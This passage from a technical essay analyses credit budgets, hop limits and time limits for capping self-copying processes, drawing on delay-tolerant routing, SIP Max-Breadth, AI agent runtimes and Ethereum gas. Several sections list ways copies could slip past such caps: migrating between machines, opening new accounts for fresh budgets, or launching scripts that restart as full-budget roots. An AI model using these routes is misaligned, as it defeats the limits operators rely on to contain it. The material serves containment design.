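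The third assumption is that the system deducts every birth from the budget. A copy that can start a child without that deduction has no cap on its births. Zhu and Wang give a less obvious case, in which one valid reservation produces two actions but the accounts record only one. A request to start a child could fail in this way if the parent sent it twice and the receiving machine acted on it both times.

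A budget is easier to enforce on births than on the tokens that agents consume, because a birth always uses one credit, which can be deducted from the parent's budget before the child starts. Ye and Tan explain that the number of tokens a call to a language model uses is known only after the call finishes, so a single large call can exceed the budget before any monitor can stop it. They report no conservation violations in 50 trials with three agents, but in one trial an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. This overrun did not count as a violation because the rule they tested concerned the budgets handed out, which did fit within the total.

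If the recorded price is too low, the cap fails without any visible sign. Khan simulated a model provider that reported only part of what it charged. When the provider reported the full cost, none of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget. When it reported half, 666 did. When it reported a fifth, all 1,000 did, by an average of 138%, while the library's accounts still showed spending within the limit.

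Finally, no credit may have two owners at once. The proof treats handing over c credits as a single event that lowers one holding and raises another. If the child receives its credits but the parent's holding doesn't fall, H rises and the equation no longer holds. To rule this out, Zhu and Wang give every credit its own identity instead of tracking only balances, and argue by induction over the steps of an execution that each credit always has exactly one owner. Identities also help when two branches of work merge. An agent that receives three credits from each of two others has six only if all six are different, which can't be determined from the balances alone.

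## How the split shapes the family tree

A budget caps the number of copies in a family, but the way each parent divides its credits determines how deep the family grows and how long it takes to reach full size. If a root has 16 credits and every copy must keep one, three simple rules for dividing them all produce a family of exactly 16.

- Under *halving*, a parent gives each new child half of what it holds at the time. The root gives away 8 credits, then 4, then 2, then 1, and its children do the same with what they receive.
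- Under *one each*, a parent gives every child a single credit. None of the children can reproduce, so the root makes all 15 itself.
- Under *all but one*, a parent gives its child everything except the credit it has to keep. Each copy then has one child, and the family is a straight line.

If each child gets one credit, every child is at depth 1, and if each child gets all but one of its parent's credits, the last copy is at depth 15. Under halving, a credit goes through four splits as the budget falls from 16 to 1, and at each split it either stays with the parent or moves to a child. A credit that moves every time ends up at depth 4, the maximum. The 16 credits take the 16 possible combinations of staying and moving, one each, so the finished family has one copy at depth 0, four at depth 1, six at depth 2, four at depth 3 and one at depth 4.

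To compare speed, suppose every copy with at least two credits makes one child per round. Halving then takes the family from 1 copy to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Under the other two rules, only one copy at a time has credits to give away, so the family grows by one copy per round. When S is a power of two, log₂ S in the table is the number of halvings that reduce S to 1.

| Rule | Depth, 16 credits | Rounds, 16 credits | Depth, S credits | Rounds, S credits |
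| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving | 4 | 4 | log₂ S | log₂ S |
| One each | 1 | 15 | 1 | S − 1 |
| All but one | 15 | 15 | S − 1 | S − 1 |

With 1,024 credits, halving takes ten rounds and the other rules take 1,023.

No rule can beat halving on this measure. If each copy makes at most one child per round, the family can at most double, so it needs at least four rounds to reach 16. Only an even split reaches 16 in four rounds. In the three rounds after the first split, each copy can build a family of at most eight, so any credits beyond eight on either side would still be unused after the fourth round. When the stock isn't a power of two, an uneven split can be just as fast. Ten credits need four rounds whether the first split is 5 and 5 or 8 and 2.

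All this assumes that a parent starts one child per round. In the Codex code review, one root starts six helpers at once, and a root that can do that completes a one-each family in a single round. Halving is worthwhile only when starting a copy takes up a parent's time or a parent has to wait for an opportunity to start one. Even then, a large share given to a child with nothing to do stays there unused.

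### When a hop limit and a budget coincide

Now suppose that a parent can pass on all its credits and always divides them equally among b children, where b is at least 2. If the root starts with b^h credits, each of its children receives b^(h−1), and a copy at depth d receives b^(h−d). At depth h each copy holds one credit, which it can't divide, so the family ends after exactly h generations.

The exponent in that expression, h − d, is the number a copy at depth d would hold under a hop limit of h. For b = 2 and h = 4, the two schemes look like this, with a further column for a budget in which every birth uses up a credit:

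| Depth | Copies | Hop limit | Credits each, if births are free | Credits each, if births use one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The family has 31 copies, although the fourth column starts at 16 credits. Those credits limit only the number of copies that hold at least one, so parents that keep none are not counted. By the end, only the last generation holds any. The root needs the 30 credits in the last column to cover all 30 births.

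The match holds only while every parent makes exactly two children. If the root makes ten, the hop limit lets it give each of them a 3. In the table, a 3 is equivalent to eight credits, so the root has handed out the equivalent of 80 credits after starting with 16. Under the budget, it would have had nothing left after the second child. A hop limit is therefore equivalent to a divided budget with an assumed branching factor, but it does not enforce that factor.

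If a system enforces a lifetime cap on children, hop limits need less bookkeeping than budgets but are less flexible. With a cap of two children and a hop limit of 2, a root can have six descendants only as two children and four grandchildren, whereas a budget of six credits allows six descendants arranged in any shape.

### Smallest units and rounding

Halving stops at depth 4 only because credits are indivisible. If they could be split indefinitely, 20 rounds of halving would produce more than a million copies, each holding about 0.000015 of a credit. The holdings would still add up to 16, so conserving credits doesn't by itself limit the number of copies.

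A minimum holding limits the number of copies. If every copy must hold at least u, a stock of S can support at most S / u copies. Programmers can end up with a very small u without choosing one. A program that uses the usual 64-bit format for fractions can halve 16 a total of 1,078 times before the result rounds to zero, which amounts to a hop limit of 1,078 with two branches at every step. Money has a milder form of the problem. If a copy needed only one of the units in Khan's library, a thousandth of a cent, a dollar would permit 100,000 copies. A system that divides money among its agents should therefore set a separate, larger minimum for starting a new agent.

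When births don't use up credits, rounding both shares up does more harm than in the earlier example, where each birth used one. A single credit becomes two, one for each copy. Each copy can then split its credit the same way, so the family doubles forever.

A program that forbids copies with one credit from reproducing avoids the endless case, but it can still exceed its cap if it rounds both shares up. Seventeen credits become two shares of 9, each 9 becomes two 5s, and the shares continue through 3 and 2 down to 1, giving 32 copies after five doublings. Rounding both shares down stays within the cap but wastes credits. Fifteen credits split into 7s, then 3s, then 1s, and produce only eight copies. Rounding one share up and the other down gives exactly as many copies as there are credits.

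### Spray and Wait

Researchers have studied halving most closely as a way of delivering messages between moving devices. Spyropoulos, Psounis and Raghavendra introduced the method in *Spray and wait* (2005) and analysed it at length in *Efficient Routing in Intermittently Connected Mobile Networks* (2008).

A delay-tolerant network hardly ever has a complete path from sender to recipient. *State-of-the-Art Routing Protocols for Delay Tolerant Networks* (Feng and Chin, 2012) describes one used to track zebras. Each animal wears a sensor that records its movements, and the researchers collect the data with a mobile base station that a given zebra may not meet for days or weeks. When two zebras come close, their sensors exchange data, so any zebra that later meets the base station can deliver the records of others. Networks of cars, soldiers or rescue workers can operate the same way. A device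 stores a message, carries it as it moves and passes it on when it meets another device.

In the simplest method, the sender carries the message until it happens to meet the recipient. This needs only one transmission but can take extremely long. Flooding, or *epidemic routing*, is the other extreme: every device with the message copies it to every device it meets. Flooding would always find the quickest route if radio time and memory were unlimited, but in practice the copies compete for both.

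Spray and Wait limits the number of devices that may carry a message to L. In the terms used so far, each carrier is a copy and L is a stock of kept credits. A device holding eight credits stores the message once, along with the number 8. The version called *binary spraying* works as follows:

1. The sender starts with L credits.
2. Any carrier with more than one credit that meets a device without the message gives it the message and half the credits.
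3. A carrier with one credit stops spraying and waits. It hands the message only to the recipient, if it ever meets them.

*Beyond Traditional DTN Routing* (2011) specifies that a carrier with an odd number of credits keeps the larger half and passes on the smaller, so the total stays at L. A simpler version, *source spraying*, uses the one-each rule, in which the sender gives one credit to each of the first L − 1 devices it meets. Delivery needs no credit, so a message with 16 credits takes at most 15 transmissions to spread and one to arrive, as long as no device misreports its credits.

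### Why halving spreads copies fastest

Here a parent can reproduce only when it meets another device. Spyropoulos and colleagues proved that halving is still the fastest rule on average. They call a carrier *active* if it has more than one credit. Any splitting rule can be drawn as a tree of numbers with L at the top, where each number above 1 branches into the two parts it splits into, until only 1s remain. Every such tree contains L − 1 splits, so rules differ only in how many splits can be in progress at once. The more active carriers there are, the sooner one of them meets a new device. Halving produces the balanced tree, which has the most numbers at each level and therefore the most active carriers at each step.

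The proof is short and informal, and it assumes that all devices move independently and with the same statistical pattern. If some devices travel much more than others, it would make sense to give them more than half.

Once all the credits are in place, the splitting rule no longer matters. Suppose two given devices meet after a time M on average, and their chance of meeting doesn't depend on how long they have been apart. With L carriers, the first one meets the recipient after M / L on average, so doubling the number of copies halves the wait.

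The whole delay includes the spraying as well. Take 100 devices, any two of which meet every 100 hours on average. The equations in the 2008 paper, with the number of active carriers set to suit each rule, give these average delivery times:

| Copies allowed (L) | Source spraying | Binary spraying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 2 | 50.5 hours | 50.5 hours |
| 4 | 26.5 hours | 26.3 hours |
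| 8 | 15.9 hours | 14.5 hours |
| 16 | 12.6 hours | 8.9 hours |

The all-but-one rule would take as long as source spraying, since it too has only one active carrier at a time. With four copies, the choice of rule makes almost no difference, because spraying ends long before the wait does. With 16 copies, source spraying takes about 16 hours to place them all, while halving takes about six.

The first extra copy saves almost 50 hours, while the last eight together save fewer than six under halving. In *Supporting Materials for "Enabling Inter-domain DTN Communications by Networked Static Gateways"*, He, Lee and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in simulations of a ten-device network, where allowing a single replication cut the average delay by more than 40%.

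Flooding without congestion, the fastest possible method, would take 5.2 hours in the same example, so using 16 copies takes about 1.7 times as long. This agrees with simulations by Spyropoulos and colleagues, in which 30 devices using a handful of transmissions per message came within 1.5 to 2 times the best delay. They also showed that the number of copies needed to stay within a chosen multiple of the best delay depends only on that multiple and the number of devices. The size of the area and the range of the radios affect how often devices meet, but they change both methods' delays by the same factor. As the network grows, the share of devices that need a copy falls.

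### Against flooding

Those calculations favor flooding because they ignore congestion. When Spyropoulos and colleagues simulated 100 devices with limited radio capacity and heavy traffic, flooding delivered fewer than half of the messages, while almost all the other methods they tried delivered over 90%. Spray and Wait needed about a tenth as many transmissions as the flooding methods, and it was also faster when capacity was scarce.

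In *Performance Evaluation of Delay Tolerant Network Protocols to Improve Nepal Earthquake Rescue*, Liu and Radenkovic (2026) ran a more recent comparison using binary spraying with 16 credits. They simulated the first 12 hours after an earthquake in Kathmandu, when 120 victims' phones sent distress messages to 30 rescuers, and trucks and drones helped carry the messages.

| | Flooding | Spray and Wait, L = 16 |
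| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages delivered, of 484 | 75 | 458 |
| Transmissions | 3,434,668 | 7,532 |
| Handovers per delivered message, average | 10.6 | 3.3 |
| Average delay of delivered messages | 406 seconds | 1,238 seconds |

The budget allowed 16 transmissions for each of 484 messages, or 7,744 in total, and the simulation used 7,532. It used nearly all of them because carriers go on spraying after a message is delivered. As *Social-aware Opportunistic Routing* (2014) points out, they don't find out that it has arrived. No message passed through more than five handovers, four for the generations of the halving tree and one for the delivery. If all 16 carriers were equally likely to make the delivery, the average would be three handovers.

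Flooding made about 7,100 transmissions per message in a network of 177 devices, so each device must have received the same message about 40 times on average. A victim's phone had room for only five to ten messages, and presumably kept dropping messages and accepting them again. Giving the rescuers ten times as much memory raised deliveries only from 62 to 77. Liu and Radenkovic explain that the shorter delay under flooding is misleading because it is measured only on the few messages that were easy to deliver.

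In *Evaluating Performance Characteristic of Opportunistic Routing Protocols* (2026), Cao and Radenkovic simulated an earthquake during a football match and got a similar result. Flooding made between 2,303 and 4,253 surplus transmissions for every message it delivered. Spray and Wait made between 9 and 11, and in this study it was also quicker. The two studies share an author and a simulator, and both gave the devices little memory for the traffic they carried, so their results are better evidence about crowded networks than about flooding in general.

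A hop limit would not have achieved this. A limit of five handovers allows every path that messages took under Spray and Wait in Kathmandu, but it also lets the sender copy its message to each of the other 176 devices. The original flooding protocol had a hop limit, and in the experiments that Feng and Chin describe, lowering it from eight to one cut deliveries from 100% to 80%.

### When the budget is too small

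A message with too few copies may never arrive. In the calculations above, every device eventually meets every other, so even a single copy gets through. Diana and Lochin (2011), in *Modelling the Delay Distribution of Binary Spray and Wait Routing Protocol*, considered 20 devices that each meet only between two and eight of the others. Even though they ignored lost messages and full memories, only 18% of messages arrived when each had four copies, and 57% when each had eight. The rest ended up with carriers that would never meet the recipient.

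The rule for splitting credits limits how many handovers a message can make, including delivery. With four credits, halving allows at most three, so the message can't reach a recipient further away than that, however long it waits. Passing on all but one credit would allow four. The difference is much larger with 16 credits, where giving each new carrier one credit allows two handovers, halving allows five, and passing on all but one allows sixteen. Halving is the best rule when the recipient could be anywhere in a well-mixed crowd, but a poor one when the message has to cross a long line of devices that stay near their own places. Passing on all but one can reach further along such a line, although its single chain can easily go in the wrong direction.

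A simulated tsunami warning failed in this way. In *Investigating the Suitability of Delay Tolerant Networks for Broadcasting Tsunami Warnings*, Graham and Radenkovic (2026) tried to send messages from a seismic station in the Indonesian city of Palu to the disaster agency's office, using radios in passing cars. They allowed 30 minutes, the time the 2018 tsunami took to arrive. Spray and Wait delivered no messages. Flooding delivered very few, and those took between 20 and 40 handovers. In the version of Spray and Wait they describe, only the source sprays, so a message could make at most two handovers. Halving the budget at each handover would not have helped, because 20 handovers require 2^19 credits, over half a million, which is too many to limit copying among 238 simulated cars. But even flooding delivered so few messages that the network was probably too slow for any method to meet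 the deadline reliably.

One remedy is to hold some credits back. Bulut, Wang and Szymanski, in *Time Dependent Message Spraying for Routing in Intermittently Connected Networks*, propose spraying only a few copies at first and more as the deadline approaches. This saves copies when the message arrives early, but it doesn't help if none of the carriers goes near the recipient.

On a university campus, for instance, most people stay around their own building, so all the copies may end up with neighbours of the sender. Spyropoulos and colleagues dealt with this case by changing what happens to the last credit. In a variant called *Spray and Focus*, instead of waiting, a carrier with one credit hands over both the message and the credit if it meets a device that has been near the recipient more recently. It then stops being a carrier. In simulations where most devices kept to a small home area,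 this delivered messages five to six times faster than Spray and Wait, with only a few more transmissions. L still limits how many devices can carry the message at once, but not how many carry it over its lifetime, because each handover moves a credit to a new carrier without using it up.

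## Credits that return when a copy ends

Under Spray and Focus, many carriers can use one credit in turn, because each hands it on and stops carrying. A self-copying process can similarly reuse its credits if a copy that ends gives them back to its parent. These *returned credits* still limit how many copies can run at once, but not how many can be made over time.

Under the original divided budget, the credits held (H) plus the births so far (N) always came to B, the root's starting budget. Suppose now that when a copy ends, its parent receives whatever the copy still held, plus the one credit that its birth used up. If the parent has already ended, another living copy receives them. Let E be the number of the root's descendants that have ended. Each ending raises both H and E by one, so after every event

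H + N − E = B

The number of descendants still running is N − E. Since H can't be negative, this is at most B, so at most B + 1 copies run at once, including the root. But N can keep growing, because each copy that ends allows one more birth. A root with a single credit can start a child, wait for it to end, and start another. At one child per second, that makes 86,400 births a day, with never more than two copies running.

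The limit on depth disappears too. A root with two credits could start copy 1, which starts copy 2 and then ends. If the returned credit goes to copy 2, that copy can start copy 3 and end, and so on through any number of generations, with no more than three copies running at once.

The maximum birth rate depends on how long copies last. If every copy runs for at least τ seconds, each credit allows at most one birth every τ seconds, so a family with B credits can make at most B / τ births per second. With 60 credits and copies that last one second, that is about 5.2 million births a day. If a faster machine finishes each copy in a tenth of a second, the same 60 credits allow about 52 million.

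### SIP's Max-Breadth

SIP, the internet telephone protocol, uses returned credits. In 2007 a security review of the proposed loop check found the many-address version of the forking attack, which loop detection alone could not stop. According to the IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, the working group responded by adding a mechanism it had already been discussing separately. Each request would carry a number called Max-Breadth alongside its hop limit, Max-Forwards.

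The 2008 document by Sparks and colleagues sets out how a proxy must treat the number:

1. The caller's device may set Max-Breadth, and the recommended value is 60. If a request arrives without one, the proxy must add it, again preferably as 60.
2. A proxy that forwards a request to several destinations at once divides the number among them, in any proportions, with at least 1 for each.
3. The shares on all forwarded requests that have not yet had a final response may never add up to more than the proxy received. (A final response settles a request, for example because the line is busy or somebody has answered. "Ringing" is only a progress report.)
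4. When a final response arrives, that branch's share becomes available again, and the proxy can use it for a destination it hasn't tried.
5. A proxy without enough breadth for the parallel branches it wants can try destinations one after another or tell the caller to contact them directly. Otherwise it must reject the request with error 440, "Max-Breadth Exceeded".

Each proxy must also have its own ceiling, preferably 60, and overwrite any larger number it receives, so a caller gains nothing by asking for 6,000. Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2007) explained in *Limiting the number of concurrent branches for a Session Initiation Protocol request* that they chose 60 because it is 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, so it divides easily into small shares.

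Suppose proxy A receives a call with a Max-Forwards of 70 and a Max-Breadth of 60. What it sends on depends on how it forwards the call:

| What happens | Max-Forwards sent | Max-Breadth sent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A forwards to B and C at once | 69 to each | 30 to each |
| A tries B, gets an error, then tries C | 69 to each | 60 to each |
| A forwards to B, which forwards to C | 69, then 68 | 60, then 60 |

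In the second row, A hands out 120 units of breadth from a stock of 60, but never has more than 60 in use.

In the third row, Max-Forwards falls at every hop and Max-Breadth stays the same. A proxy may not lower Max-Breadth for each hop or otherwise use it to restrict how far a request travels, because Max-Forwards already limits distance and the two limits are supposed to work independently. If every hop used up a unit of breadth, forking a call would also shorten its reach. Splitting a call among 30 destinations would leave each branch with a breadth of 2, enough for only a couple more proxies even with a Max-Forwards of 69. Under the actual rules, a branch with a breadth of 1 can travel as far as Max-Forwards allows, and it can even fork if each proxy tries one destination at a time.

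Sparks and colleagues illustrate the return of credits with a proxy that has a Max-Breadth of 4 and eight destinations to try. It forwards the request to four of them with a breadth of 1 each, using its full allowance. When one of the four fails, the amount in use drops to 3, and the proxy can try a fifth. If every attempt fails, it eventually tries all eight, never more than four at a time. Once an attempt succeeds, the proxy may not start new branches.

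After asking a branch to stop, the proxy must wait for the final response before it can reuse that branch's share. One forwarded request can produce several success replies, so Sparks and colleagues warn programmers not to subtract the same branch's share twice. A caller that receives error 440 knows that the request did not reach every possible destination and can try again with a narrower search.

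Commercial software has adopted the scheme. Oracle's *Forking SIP Requests*, part of the documentation for a telephone application server, describes a default of 60 and an even split among branches unless the application sets its own shares. If the active shares total more than the incoming request allowed, the server raises an error, and the application can reply with 440 or adjust the shares and try again. The check is on by default, but an administrator can switch it off.

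### What 60 limits

A Max-Breadth of 60 allows at most 60 unfinished requests at any one depth, because their shares add up to no more than 60 and each share is at least 1. The total across all depths can be higher, because a proxy can pass on its entire breadth and then wait for the replies, leaving the request it received unfinished too. With a Max-Forwards of 70, one call can have at most 1 + 70 × 60 = 4,201 unfinished requests, compared with at least 2^70 in the original attack. Max-Breadth therefore limits the number of parallel branches, but the memory needed for waiting requests also depends on the hop limit.

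Max-Breadth has a much smaller effect on total traffic. With a hop limit of 20, two-way forking at every proxy and no loop detection, one call produces 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 requests. If each request takes one second to handle and waiting takes no work, servers of unlimited capacity would get through them all in 21 seconds without Max-Breadth, with over a million requests in the last second. With Max-Breadth allowing 60 requests at a time, handling them all would take about 34,950 seconds, or 9.7 hours.

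That figure assumes that all 60 branches stay busy, but not all of them would. If each proxy splits its breadth as evenly as possible, 60 becomes 30, then 15, then 8 and 7. By depth 5, 28 requests have a breadth of 2 and four have a breadth of 1. Those four branches must each work through 65,535 requests one at a time, which takes about 18 hours, while the others finish in about nine. Breadth freed elsewhere can't speed them up, because a proxy can reuse it only for its own untried destinations.

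Either way, the number of requests is 2,097,151. Sparks and colleagues say that Max-Breadth "does not decrease the aggregate traffic" of the attack and only spreads it over a longer period. They claim this gives operators a better chance to notice the attack and act against it by means outside the protocol. They advise operators to watch for gradual increases in unfinished requests and to be ready to disable the accounts involved. Under the same assumptions, operators would have about 46 hours in the ten-address attack, which produces 9,864,100 requests.

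An attacker can cancel this advantage by placing more calls, since each call has its own allowance of 60 requests. Sparks and colleagues warn that traffic could gradually build up to unreasonable levels this way. If the attacker in the example places one new call every second, about 35,000 calls are in progress after 9.7 hours, each with 60 requests being handled, or roughly 2.1 million requests altogether. The average load is then the same as it would be without Max-Breadth, so the cap has only delayed it.

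Max-Breadth also works only while its value stays with the request. If a call passes from SIP into the ordinary telephone network and back, and the equipment at the borders loses the call's history, an attacker can build a loop in which Max-Breadth doesn't even limit the number of simultaneous messages.

### The alternative they rejected

In their 2007 draft, Sparks and colleagues left open whether finished branches should give their breadth back for reuse. They acknowledged that spreading out the traffic might not be enough, but feared that a ban on reuse could break existing systems. The 2008 document allowed reuse and listed the ban among the rejected alternatives.

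According to that document, if breadth were never returned, a call could cause at most as many transactions as its initial Max-Breadth. Strictly, this limits branches rather than transactions, because Max-Breadth doesn't fall at each hop. A single branch can pass through many proxies, and each hop is another transaction. Without reuse, the shares given out at any one depth would still total at most 60 over the life of the call. A call with a Max-Forwards of 70 could therefore cause at most 4,200 forwarded requests, and one with a limit of 20 at most 1,200, however many addresses the attacker had. The number of requests in any version of the attack would be at most a fixed multiple of the number of calls placed, which neither the hop limit nor loop detection can achieve.

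Sparks and colleagues rejected the idea because it would "dramatically change the potential reach of requests", and because people believed it would break existing deployments. The proxy with four credits and eight destinations, for example, would try four destinations and never reach the rest. Trying destinations one at a time would also become harder. At present a proxy can give its full 60 credits to each destination in turn. Without reuse, a proxy with three destinations would have to divide the credits in advance, giving each destination 20. If the next two proxies also had three destinations each, the shares would fall to about 6 and then 2, and a fourth such proxy could not try all three.

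It is less clear how often real calls would run into this, because the document presents the damage to deployments as a belief and cites no measurements. Lawrence and colleagues had earlier observed that in most networks only one or two proxies on a call's route fork it. Two forking proxies with seven destinations each would need a breadth of 49, which is within the recommended 60. A larger starting value could also have accommodated more unusual networks. With 1,000 units that never return and a limit of 70 hops, one call could cause at most 70,000 forwarded requests, which is a lot for one call but far fewer than 2^71. The objection is therefore much stronger against a small budget than against the principle of never returning it.

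### Lending fuel to an agent

The same question arises for AI agents, but a child agent usually uses up part of what it receives. In *L3M*, Amazon's agent runtime, each unit of fuel allows one call to a language model. When a parent starts a child, it lends the child some of its own fuel. The runtime keeps each agent's limit and fuel use in a record that the agent cannot write to. When the runtime retires a child, the loan goes back to the parent.

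The runtime retires an agent by removing its authority to run, and retires all of its descendants with it, starting with the deepest. This order prevents two agents from spending the same credits, which could happen if a child's loan were returned while a grandchild was still using part of it.

The theorem about fuel covers one operation, in which a parent makes a batch of loans. If the batch succeeds, the new children's limits plus whatever the parent has left add up to no more than the parent's limit before the batch. A computer has checked the proof, and the theorem is about code that the runtime actually runs. But the theorem does not cover a whole run, a limit acknowledged in the paper. Covering one would require another invariant, a condition that stays true through every later loan, return and update.

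Suppose a parent has 100 units and lends 60 to a child, which uses 45 and retires. If only the 15 unused units return, the parent has 55, and the family can never make more than 100 model calls in total. If all 60 return, the parent has 100 again, although the family has already made 45 calls. The parent can keep lending 60 units this way, so the total number of calls has no limit even though every batch of loans satisfies the theorem. *L3M* says that the runtime rebuilds the parent's account from its live children, which is compatible with either rule. Fuel limits an entire run only if the rebuilt account still deducts what retired children used.

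Talluri and colleagues' budget tracker avoids this problem because the remaining budget can only go down, no matter which child uses it. If a child fails and the system tries again, the new attempt can use only what the failed one left. Their theorem therefore holds for any sequence of retries, changes of plan, skipped steps and abandoned tasks.

Deducting used fuel correctly still doesn't limit how many children an agent can start over time, unless starting a child also uses fuel. A child that ends without calling the model returns all its fuel, and the parent can give that fuel to another child. In L3M this could happen quickly, because agents can write programs that start and retire children without a separate model call for each step. If a single budget covers both model calls and running copies, returning credit when a copy ends will be wrong for one of them, because ending a copy frees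 its place but doesn't undo its model calls.

### When to limit living copies

A cap on living copies is the right limit when the harm comes from copies running at the same time. Memory, processor time and open connections become available again when a copy ends. A fork bomb, for example, would not exhaust these resources if its programs ran one after another.

Returning credits also suits a service that runs indefinitely. Suppose a company's support system starts one helper agent for each customer request. With a lifetime budget of 1,000 births, the system stops at the 1,001st request, even if every helper behaved perfectly. With 20 returnable credits, it can run for years with at most 20 helpers at once. If a helper crashes, the system can replace it without permanently losing capacity, provided it can confirm that the old one has ended.

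A cap on living copies is the wrong limit when each copy does something that lasts. Zhu and Wang give the examples of an agent allowed to spend $500, one allowed 20 changes to a live system and one allowed 100 paid calls to an outside service. If each helper makes one change and then ends, a cap of 20 living helpers allows any number of changes, because each helper that ends makes room for another. In the telephone attack, a victim added as an extra destination at every fork would still receive all the messages, but more slowly.

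A slower flood is easier to stop, but only if someone is watching and able to stop it. The 9.7 hours in the example may be plenty for an operator on duty but too little if the operator has left for the weekend. That figure is also based on one second per request. At a tenth of a second, the flood would be over in 58 minutes.

A system can limit both how many copies run at once and how many are ever started by keeping two separate numbers. Each birth takes one place and one permission. When the copy ends, its place becomes available again, but its permission stays used up. With 20 places and 1,000 permissions, the support system never runs more than 20 helpers at once or starts more than 1,000 in total. The issuer of the budget can keep the system going indefinitely by providing 1,000 new permissions each day and letting unused ones lapse. A sudden rise in births then stops at that day's allowance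 unless the issuer decides to allow more.

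## Work, time, reach and income: what a cap on copies does not limit

The customer-support system's 20 places and 1,000 permissions do not limit how much each helper does. If a root and its nine descendants each call a language model once a minute and never finish, they make more than five million calls a year, while total births stay at nine.

Ye and Tan recount a case of this kind from late 2025. Two of the four agents in a research system fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A cap of four agents would have made no difference, because the loop ran between agents that already existed.

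### Machines, roots and helpers that nobody counts

A copy can also reach many machines without increasing the population. It starts a child on a new machine, then ends and deletes itself from the old one. If its credit returns to the child, the child can do the same. A family that moves this way once an hour visits 8,760 machines in a year, and it has only one member except during a brief overlap at each move.

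Spent credits stop this after B moves, and a hop limit stops it after h, if the system treats each move as a birth. Some systems can transfer a running program to another machine, and the program keeps all its credits and hops if the system treats it as the same copy. Such a system needs a separate charge for moving. That charge limits only the machines a copy runs on, and a copy that stays in one place may still be able to log in to a thousand others.

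Since each root has its own cap, N roots with B credits each allow N × B births. This total is manageable if a person decides how many roots to start, but not if the copies can decide. Suppose each new user account comes with a root and five credits, and copies can open accounts. A copy that runs out of credits can open another account, so neither N nor the number of births has a limit. The issuer can prevent this by drawing every root's budget from a single finite stock. With 1,000 credits in stock and 50 for each root, the issuer can supply 20 roots, and all the families together can have at most 1,000 births.

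Copies can also delegate work to other programs or to people. A copy might schedule a script to run every night, or send jobs to another company's agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A system that counts only copies deducts no credit for any of these helpers. The script is a particular problem if it can launch the original program, because the new instance may start as a root with a full budget.

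### Two kinds of time limit

An expiry date shared by all copies guarantees that the family will end, but does not keep it small. A family that starts with one copy, doubles every t minutes and must stop after T minutes has 2^(T/t) copies at the end.

| Doubling time | Copies after one hour |
| --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 64 |
| 5 minutes | 4,096 |
| 1 minute | about 1.2 × 10^18 |

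Halving the doubling time squares the number of copies that exist at the expiry date, so a date that keeps the number low enough on slow machines may allow far too many copies on fast ones.

A lifetime that restarts with each copy is a much weaker limit. Suppose every copy may run for ten minutes and starts two children just before it ends. The population doubles every ten minutes and never has to stop, because no copy exceeds its lifetime. If each copy starts only one child, the family stays small but can last forever for the same reason.

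Time limits become more useful in combination with other limits:

- With a hop limit of h and a lifetime of ℓ for each copy, the whole family ends within (h + 1) × ℓ. Five hops and ten-minute lifetimes allow one hour.
- With B births that use up their credits, the copies' combined running time is at most (B + 1) × ℓ. Nine credits and ten-minute lifetimes allow 100 minutes, whether the copies run together or in turn.
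- With a family-wide expiry date and a cap on living copies, combined running time is at most the cap multiplied by the time allowed. Twenty places and an eight-hour expiry date allow 160 hours, even if many helpers use each place.

In Ye and Tan's scheme, each agent works under a contract with a start time and a duration. Unlike credits, this time doesn't have to be divided among a parent's children, because three children can all use the same hour. But no child should have a later deadline than its parent. Otherwise, a parent with one minute left could give its child ten minutes, and the work could continue past the parent's deadline.

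Running time does add up, so a parent can divide it among its children. In the example from Talluri and colleagues, the root has 300 seconds and its three children receive 120, 30 and 60, or 210 in total. If the children start together, they can all use their full allowances within 120 seconds of clock time.

### One budget for births and work

A budget counted in work instead of births closes several of these gaps at once. Suppose the root starts with W units, each unit of work uses up one, and each birth uses up c. Parents divide whatever remains. If H is the total that all copies hold, U the work done so far and N the number of births, then after every event

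H + U + cN = W

Neither H nor U can be negative, so births can't exceed W / c and work can't exceed W. If a family has 1,000 model calls and each birth uses 20, it can have at most 50 births, which would leave no calls for work. After ten births, it would have 800 calls left.

The practical maximum is lower because each copy needs some calls to do its work. If every copy, including the root, needs at least 30 calls to be useful, the family can have only 19 births.

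The same budget can cover moves, scripts and hired helpers if the system deducts units for them. But a copy could still keep one last unit and sit idle for years. Deducting r units for each hour a copy runs would prevent this, because with a total budget of W units, the copies' combined running time can't exceed W / r hours.

### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum, a blockchain whose participants' computers all run the same programs, has a divided work budget. Each transaction comes with an amount of *gas*, and every operation uses some of it. A contract, which is a program on Ethereum, can call another contract and pass it part of the remaining gas. The caller waits for the call to finish and gets back any unused gas. In the terms used here, each call is a birth, and the unfinished calls are the living copies. Because callers wait, the living copies always form a single chain.

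Gas alone allowed very long chains of calls. RareSkills explains that a call once used only 40 gas, and that a caller could pass on all the gas it had left. With 5.5 million gas, a chain could in principle have been 137,500 calls deep. Ethereum therefore also had a hop limit, and calls beyond a depth of 1,024 failed.

Ethereum's *Proposals to adjust memory gas costs* describes how a malicious contract could use up this limit by calling itself 1,023 times before calling a victim's contract. The victim's contract could have plenty of gas but no hops left, so any call it made would fail. If it didn't check for the failure, it might, for example, record a payment it had never made.

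*EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) replaced the depth limit with a rule that a caller may pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas. If it tries to pass on more, the call goes ahead with the maximum instead of failing. Even if the earlier calls use no gas themselves, a call d levels deep can have at most (63/64)^d of the original gas.

| Depth | Share of gas left | Left from 5.5 million gas |
| --- | --- | --- |
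| 10 | 85% | 4.7 million |
| 100 | 21% | 1.1 million |
| 340 | 0.47% | 26,000 |
| 1,024 | about one ten-millionth | about half a unit |

An attacker would have to start with about 100 billion gas to leave a victim with 10,000 at depth 1,024, while Buterin's recommended target for a whole block of transactions was 5.5 million. The 1,024 limit remains in the code, but no call can reach it.

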